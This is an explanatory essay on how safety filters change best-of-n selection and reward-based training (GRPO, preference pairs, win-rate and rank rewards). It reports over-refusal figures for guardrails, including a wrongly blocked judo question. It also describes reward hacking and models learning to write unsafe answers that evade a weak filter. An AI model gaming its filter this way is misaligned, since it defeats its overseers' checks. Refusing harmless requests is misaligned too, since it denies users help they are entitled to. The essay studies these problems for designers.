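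A safety filter may reject an answer and accept another that means the same thing. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tests safety models for this by having a language model rephrase an answer and checking whether the verdict stays the same. When the highest-ranked remaining answer closely matches a removed one, a best-of-n system could run this test on it and move to the next answer if the filter rejects any paraphrase. The match should be in the specific content that led to the removal, since all answers to one prompt resemble each other somewhat.

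### The cost of refusing legitimate requests

The 97% figure leaves out harmless prompts that sound alarming, and the rule of four rejections would refuse 64% of those. Out of a million prompts, the system would refuse about 35,000 harmless ones and 49,000 risky ones. Only about a fifth of the risky ones would have led to an unsafe answer, so the system would refuse nearly four harmless requests for every unsafe answer it prevented. Most of these harmless requests would come from users asking about violence in fiction, sport or medicine. Trying again wouldn't help them much, because the filter would probably make the same mistake.

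Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) measured this trade-off for Jev, the decision model from the tests of added labels, in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*. They used Jev to protect a small language model that answered each prompt once. The harmless prompts came from XSTest, a benchmark of safe questions that sound dangerous and similar questions that are unsafe.

| Setup | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
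|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Jev blocks prompts | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Jev blocks the worst prompts and reviews answers to doubtful ones | 5.6% | 4.0% |

Reviewing answers instead of blocking every doubtful prompt avoided most of the extra refusals, but it also meant that the system answered more harmful prompts. Not all of those answers were harmful, though. The researchers read 40 answers to harmful prompts from the setup with no filter and judged six safe.

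Some of the reviews were also wrong. Six of the thirteen answers Jev blocked at that stage were safe, including one about choking an opponent in judo. The sample is small and these were the doubtful cases, so the error rate doesn't apply to filters in general. But it suggests that a designer shouldn't treat a few rejections on a sensitive topic as proof of danger.

A system can use the number of rejections to decide how closely to check an answer, rather than whether to refuse. In the original example, only about 7% of prompts would have three or more rejections in ten, so the system could run a slower, more accurate check on those, perhaps with a larger model that reads the prompt along with the answer, and abstain only if the answer fails that check too. Jev reviewed each answer without its prompt, so it couldn't use the prompt to tell sport from assault.

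### A penalty instead of a filter

A soft penalty avoids removals altogether. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give each answer the score

r − λ × c

where r is its reward for helpfulness, c is its estimated harmfulness, and λ sets how much the harm counts. Designers often choose such weights by trial and error. Chittepu and colleagues instead set a limit on average harmfulness and use a small set of prompts to find the λ that just meets it. The search is quick, because raising λ never raises the expected harm.

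They tested best-of-n with this score on a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B, for which the method chose a λ of 0.6. According to separate models that rated helpfulness and harm, a λ of 0 produced very harmful answers, and a λ of 2 reduced helpfulness for little extra safety. But when GPT-4o-mini rated the answers, the choice of λ made almost no difference. Chittepu and colleagues think GPT-4o-mini was mixing up the two qualities, since its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models. That is plausible, but the penalty may also have improved safety less than the separate models indicated.

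Each answer's penalised score depends on that answer alone, so removing a losing answer can't change the winner. The penalty also avoids a filter's threshold, where a tiny difference in score decides whether an answer can win. But the penalty limits only the average harm. With λ at 0.6, an answer with a reward of 9 and a harm score of 5 gets 6, and beats a harmless answer with a reward of 5. If every answer in the pool is dangerous, the system still returns one of them. A hard filter would remove the dangerous answers it recognises, however helpful they are.

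*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) argues that an adjustable penalty makes it hard to get the highest reward while keeping practically every answer within a safety limit. Its method applies the limit as the model generates text, using a running total of the safety cost. If the cost estimate is wrong, unsafe answers can still get through.

A designer can combine the two approaches by filtering first and then subtracting a penalty from each remaining answer's reward, equal to its harm score times a weight λ. The number of removals could also set λ, so that harm counts for more when the filter has rejected a large part of the pool. Suppose remaining answer A has a reward of 8 and a harm score of 3, and remaining answer B has a reward of 7 and a harm score of 1. With λ at 0.4, A scores 6.8 and B scores 6.6, so the system picks A. If many rejections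 raise λ to 0.6, A scores 6.2 and B scores 6.4, so it picks B. The removed answers have then changed the ranking for a reason the designer can state and test.

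## What changes when the selected answer is used for training?

Removing a losing answer can change what a model learns even when the winner stays the same. Developers often sample several answers to a prompt, rank them, and train the model to write more answers like the best ones. Some training methods use only the winner, but others also use the losing answers.

Suppose a reward model scores answer A at 0.8, B at 0.5 and C at 0.1, and the safety filter removes C. The table shows what three common methods would do with this pool.

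| Method | Training signal with C | Training signal without C |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation: copy the winner | Write A | Write A |
| Preference pair: favour the best answer over the worst | A over C | A over B |
| Group scoring: compare each answer with the average | More of A, slightly more of B, less of C | More of A, less of B |

Training by imitation changes only if the winner changes, so the earlier results about selection rules cover it. In the preference pair, removing C leaves A as the better answer but makes B the rejected answer, the example of what not to write. Some developers instead pick the rejected answer at random from the losers. B is then picked half the time if C is in the pool and every time if it isn't.

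### Scoring against the group's average

The best-known form of group scoring is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a second model to estimate the expected reward on each prompt. GRPO avoids this extra computation by sampling a group of answers and using their average reward as the benchmark. An answer's advantage is its reward minus this average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, as *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

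With C in the group, the average reward is 0.47, so B has an advantage of +0.03 and training slightly encourages it. Removing C raises the average to 0.65, so B's advantage becomes −0.15 and training discourages it. A wins in both cases, so engineers who checked only whether the filter had changed the winner would miss the change in how training treats B.

Either sign can be right. B is better than the model's typical answer if answers like C are counted, but worse than its typical acceptable answer. In this example, B's advantage is positive only when C's reward is below 0.2.

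A single removal matters less in a large group. Removing an answer with reward r from a group of G answers with average m raises the average by (m − r) / (G − 1). This increase is 0.18 in the example but would be about 0.02 in a group of sixteen with the same average. If the filter removes half the group, though, the average changes by the difference between m and the average reward of the removed answers, regardless of group size.

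GRPO normally also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can make the effect of a removal much bigger. With this division, B's advantage goes from +0.12 with C in the group to −1 without it. When only two answers remain and their rewards differ, their advantages are always +1 and −1, no matter how close the rewards are. Suppose instead that A scores 0.80, B scores 0.79 and C scores 0.10. With C in the group, A and B get +0.72 and +0.69, so training encourages both about equally. If the filter removes C, training strongly encourages A and discourages B because of a 0.01 difference that may be noise.

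Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this kind of inflated difference an "illusory advantage". They studied image generators, where a reward model often gives similar scores to all the images for a prompt. A filter can create the same problem by removing the answers that made the scores vary.

If only one answer passes the filter, its reward equals the group average and the model learns nothing from the group. Keeping the removed answers doesn't help if the filter rejects every answer and they all get the same low reward. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) describes the equivalent problem for hard questions, where a group contributes nothing to training if all eight attempts earn zero. The model may therefore learn the least about safety from the riskiest prompts, unless the developer adds an acceptable answer from another source.

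### Win rates and ranks as rewards

Some newer methods compute rewards from comparisons within the group. In *Pref-GRPO*, a judge compares every pair of images, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Wang and colleagues found that this made training more stable than scoring each image separately and reduced reward hacking.

Under this method, removing an answer changes the other answers' rewards. Suppose A beats B and C, and B beats C. The win rates are 1, 0.5 and 0, so B is average. If the filter removes C, B's win rate falls to 0 and training discourages it. The average win rate stays at 0.5 because every comparison produces one win and one loss. With fixed rewards, removing an answer changes the average but not the other answers' rewards.

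Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, use ranks instead. Their system runs a tournament among the answers and gives each one a reward of

1 − rank / (N − 1)

where N is the size of the group and the top answer has rank 0. The third-best answer of eight gets 0.71, which is above the average of 0.5. If the filter removes four answers ranked below it, the same answer is third of four and gets 0.33, which is below average. The top three answers haven't changed, but training now discourages one that it would have encouraged.

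Zhang and colleagues compared several tournament formats by training a model with each and measuring how often its travel plans beat a set of reference plans. With eight answers per group, a round robin needs 28 comparisons, and the trained model won 32.9% of the time. A seeded knockout needs 14 comparisons and reached 32.5%. A double-elimination tournament with random seeding and the same number of comparisons reached 30.2%. To seed the knockout, the system compares every answer with an "anchor", the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next word. If the filter removes the anchor, the system has to find another or keep seeding with an answer that the model shouldn't learn to write.

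In the main test, their method won 41.8% of comparisons on travel planning, against 16.4% for GRPO with separate scores. Some of that gain may have come from their judge reading the model's reasoning and tool use, since the GRPO judge read only the final answers. But the results suggest that developers have good reason to let rewards depend on the group, as rewards based on the Elo ratings in *Reward Reasoning Model* also do. Scoring every answer separately would protect training from the effects of removal, but it could make the trained model perform worse.

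### Dropping a removed answer or keeping it in the average

A developer can exclude an answer from training but still count it in the average. Published methods differ on whether they do this, although none of those described below removes answers for safety reasons.

Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, generate a large group of answers but train on only some of them to save memory and time. They calculate the average reward from the answers they keep. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MOA*, train role-playing characters on several criteria at once. At each step, their method focuses on one criterion and drops answers whose ranking on it conflicts with their overall ranking. It sets the advantage of dropped answers to zero but still counts their rewards in the average and standard deviation. *MOA* also changes several other parts of training, so its good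 results aren't evidence for this choice in particular.

For a safety filter, the choice depends heavily on how the reward model scores unsafe answers. It may give C a low score, or the highest score in the group because C fully answers a harmful request. The table shows the advantages in both cases, before they are divided by the standard deviation.

| What the system does with C | If C's reward is 0.1 | If C's reward is 0.9 |
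|---|---|---|
| Deletes it | A +0.15, B −0.15 | A +0.15, B −0.15 |
| Counts it in the average but doesn't train on it | A +0.33, B +0.03 | A +0.07, B −0.23 |
| Trains on it with its own reward | A +0.33, B +0.03, C −0.37 | A +0.07, B −0.23, C +0.17 |
| Trains on it with a reward of 0 | A +0.37, B +0.07, C −0.43 | A +0.37, B +0.07, C −0.43 |

When the system deletes C, the advantages of A and B add up to zero because the average comes from the survivors alone. Training then shifts probability from worse survivors to better ones, but it doesn't directly push the model to write fewer answers that the filter rejects. The model's acceptable answers may improve while it still writes unacceptable ones just as often.

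If C counts in the average and has a reward of 0.1, the survivors' advantages add up to +0.37, which pushes the model towards acceptable answers in general, but if C's reward is 0.9, they add up to −0.17, which pushes the model away from acceptable answers. Training on C with its own high reward is even worse, because training then encourages C most. A developer who keeps removed answers in the group should therefore replace their rewards with a low fixed value, as in the last row.

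### Removed answers as negative examples

The last row also makes C a negative example, an answer that training makes less likely. Preference pairs can do the same by using C as the rejected answer. If removed answers are never used this way, the model learns which acceptable answers are best but gets little direct training against unacceptable ones. It may then still depend on the filter to catch them, and the filter will miss some.

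Xu and colleagues found that, in training for maths and science, keeping only the highest-reward answers "deprives the policy of negative feedback" and can make the trained model much worse. Their preferred method keeps the set of answers whose rewards vary most, which always includes some from the top and some from the bottom. When answers are simply right or wrong, it keeps equal numbers of each if there are enough. With this method, training reached the peak accuracy of ordinary GRPO at least 1.7 times as fast. Dropping answers at random does no such harm on average, because it has the same expected effect as sampling a smaller group, but a filter that removes mostly low-reward answers is closer to keeping only the best.

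In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study reward models trained on pairs made up of the winner of a pool and one of its losers. They show that the gap a reward model learns between two answers, A and B, tends to grow with the share of the generating model's other answers that fall between them in quality. A filter can raise or lower that share. If it deletes half of the generating model's answers, but none that fall between A and B, the share between them doubles, and the reward model can learn the difference more easily. But if the filter deletes mediocre answers that fall between harmful and good ones, the reward model will be worse at telling harmful answers from good ones.

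Pukdee and colleagues changed how often answers of different quality appeared in pools of four. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with harmlessness labels, the reward model became more accurate when low-scoring answers were more common and less accurate when they were rarer. Making high-scoring answers more common reduced accuracy substantially. The best mix was different for maths problems and general chat, so these results don't support keeping bad answers in every case. The study measured the reward model's accuracy and did not test the safety of a chatbot trained with it.

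Larger pools make the winner and loser easier to tell apart, but they concentrate the data on the extremes. In a test on general chat prompts, 2,048 pairs from pools of sixteen gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs from pools of two. The larger pools needed a quarter of the labels but twice as many generated answers. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend large pools when labels are expensive and small ones when labels are cheap. If a filter removes half of each pool, the developer loses some of the benefit of a large pool but still has to generate every answer in it.

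The main risk of using removed answers as negative examples is that the model learns the filter's mistakes. In the earlier example where 5% of prompts were risky, about half of the answers the filter rejects are safe, because ordinary prompts far outnumber risky ones. On harmless prompts that sound alarming, where the filter rejected 40% of safe answers, about 96% of the rejected answers are safe.

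When a filter wrongly removes an answer during selection, one user loses one answer, but the same mistake in training can affect every later answer on the subject. Random mistakes would mostly weaken the training signal. But if the filter reacts to certain words, the model will learn to avoid them and may refuse a question about choking an opponent in judo, even in a product that doesn't use the filter.

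The model may also learn to write unsafe answers that the filter misses. Wang and colleagues saw a similar problem with a reward model that tended to favour dark images. During training, the scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. If the filter is weak, this is a reason to delete removed answers and average over the rest, because the model then gets no direct reward for getting past the filter. A developer who does use removed answers as negative examples can include only those that a slower, more accurate check also rejects, and can test the trained model with a filter that wasn't used in training.

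### Mixing safety verdicts with quality labels

A developer might add the filter's verdicts to the data that trains the reward model, recording each removed answer as having lost to an acceptable one. This mixes two criteria, because one answer may have beaten a second on quality and a third on safety. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, tested such a mixture on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the rest. They checked how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

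| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Picked the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Training on the mixture roughly halved the failure rate compared with training on helpfulness alone. The reward model still preferred the harmful answer on about a quarter of the jailbreaks, because helpfulness could offset harm in the score. Siththaranjan and colleagues reduced the rate to 13.4% by having the model predict a range of scores for each answer and judging the answer by the low end of its range. Accuracy on ordinary prompts was 66.2%. They point out that a developer who knows which criterion each label used can train two models and combine them explicitly. A developer using a filter knows this, so separate models are the more natural choice.

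### The alternatives in the reward model's data

Removing answers from the reward model's training data can also change how it ranks the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when a reward model learns from people with different preferences, it ranks answers by Borda count, meaning each answer's average chance of beating the others. That average depends on which alternatives are in the data, so removing one answer can reverse the order of two others even if nobody changes their mind about either. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score, conditions that real reward models only approximate.

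Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, demonstrated this with a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, which they trained to name a favourite colour. They simulated five people, two of whom preferred red, then green, then blue, while the other three preferred blue, then red, then green. They drew 2,048 comparisons from this population, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train the language model.

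| Colour | Average win rate with green | Average win rate without green |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Blue | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Green | 0.2 | – |

The trained model almost always answered red when the data included all three colours. Without green, it almost always answered blue, which three of the five people preferred to red. Including green changed the result even though green loses to both of the other colours by a majority. The researchers also trained a model to approximate a maximal lottery, the voting method that picks at random when there is no clear winner, and this second model answered blue in both cases.

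There is a case for red as a compromise, because everyone ranks it first or second, while two people rank blue last. But that case depends on green being an option. A filter that removed every answer of one kind from the data could likewise determine which of the remaining kinds is chosen, without the developer noticing.

The experiment used invented preferences and one-word answers. A real reward model is trained on few comparisons for any one prompt and has to generalise from similar answers on other prompts, so deleting a few answers would rarely have such a clear effect. Systematic removals are more worrying. For instance, if a filter rejects most blunt answers, the remaining data may no longer show how people compare them with tactful ones.

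### Near-copies and the wrong incentive

The earlier test with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed that near-copies in a list can split the vote and lead a reward model to favour the less popular kind of answer. Xu and colleagues also give a simpler example in *RLHF and IIA*, where 60% of people like one kind of answer and 40% like another. If each list has two answers of the popular kind and one of the other, each popular answer gets 30% of the choices and the less popular one gets 40%. A reward model that assumes IIA then scores the less popular answer highest, and training teaches the language model to write the kind of answer most people don't want.

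This can happen because the language model is already good. If it writes the popular kind 80% of the time and people choose from lists of four, the formula in *RLHF and IIA* implies that the reward model will favour the less popular kind unless more than 66% of people prefer the popular one. The threshold is 76% for lists of eight and 50% for pairs, so with pairs the reward model favours the kind most people prefer. In the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 test, the reward model predicted preferences correctly about 70% of the time after training on pairs, and less than half the time after training on lists of four.

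Here, deleting an answer can correct the result. If a filter removed one of the two popular answers from every list, 60% of people would choose the remaining popular answer and 40% would choose the other, so the reward model would learn the right order. If it removed near-copies of the unpopular kind instead, the error would get worse.

Some training methods have this problem even with pairs. Inclusive learning, which aims to make a model's answers reflect the range of people's preferences, treats the probability of each answer as its reward. In an example from Xu and colleagues, there are ten ways to write the popular kind of answer and 100 to write the other. The method matches the 60–40 preference between individual answers, so the 100 unpopular answers together have most of the probability and the popular kind has only 13%. Because there are usually more ways to phrase a long answer than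 a short one, the method also encourages the model to write at length.

Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice from a list into several pairwise choices, though they warn that this may have flaws too. It wouldn't help in the 60–40 example. People pick the unpopular answer 40% of the time, and the system records each pick as a win over every popular answer. Each popular answer beats the unpopular one only 30% of the time, so the unpopular answer still comes out ahead. Pairing the winner with a random loser keeps the same ratio. To avoid the error, the developer has to ask people or judges about each pair separately, so that near-copies can't split the vote.
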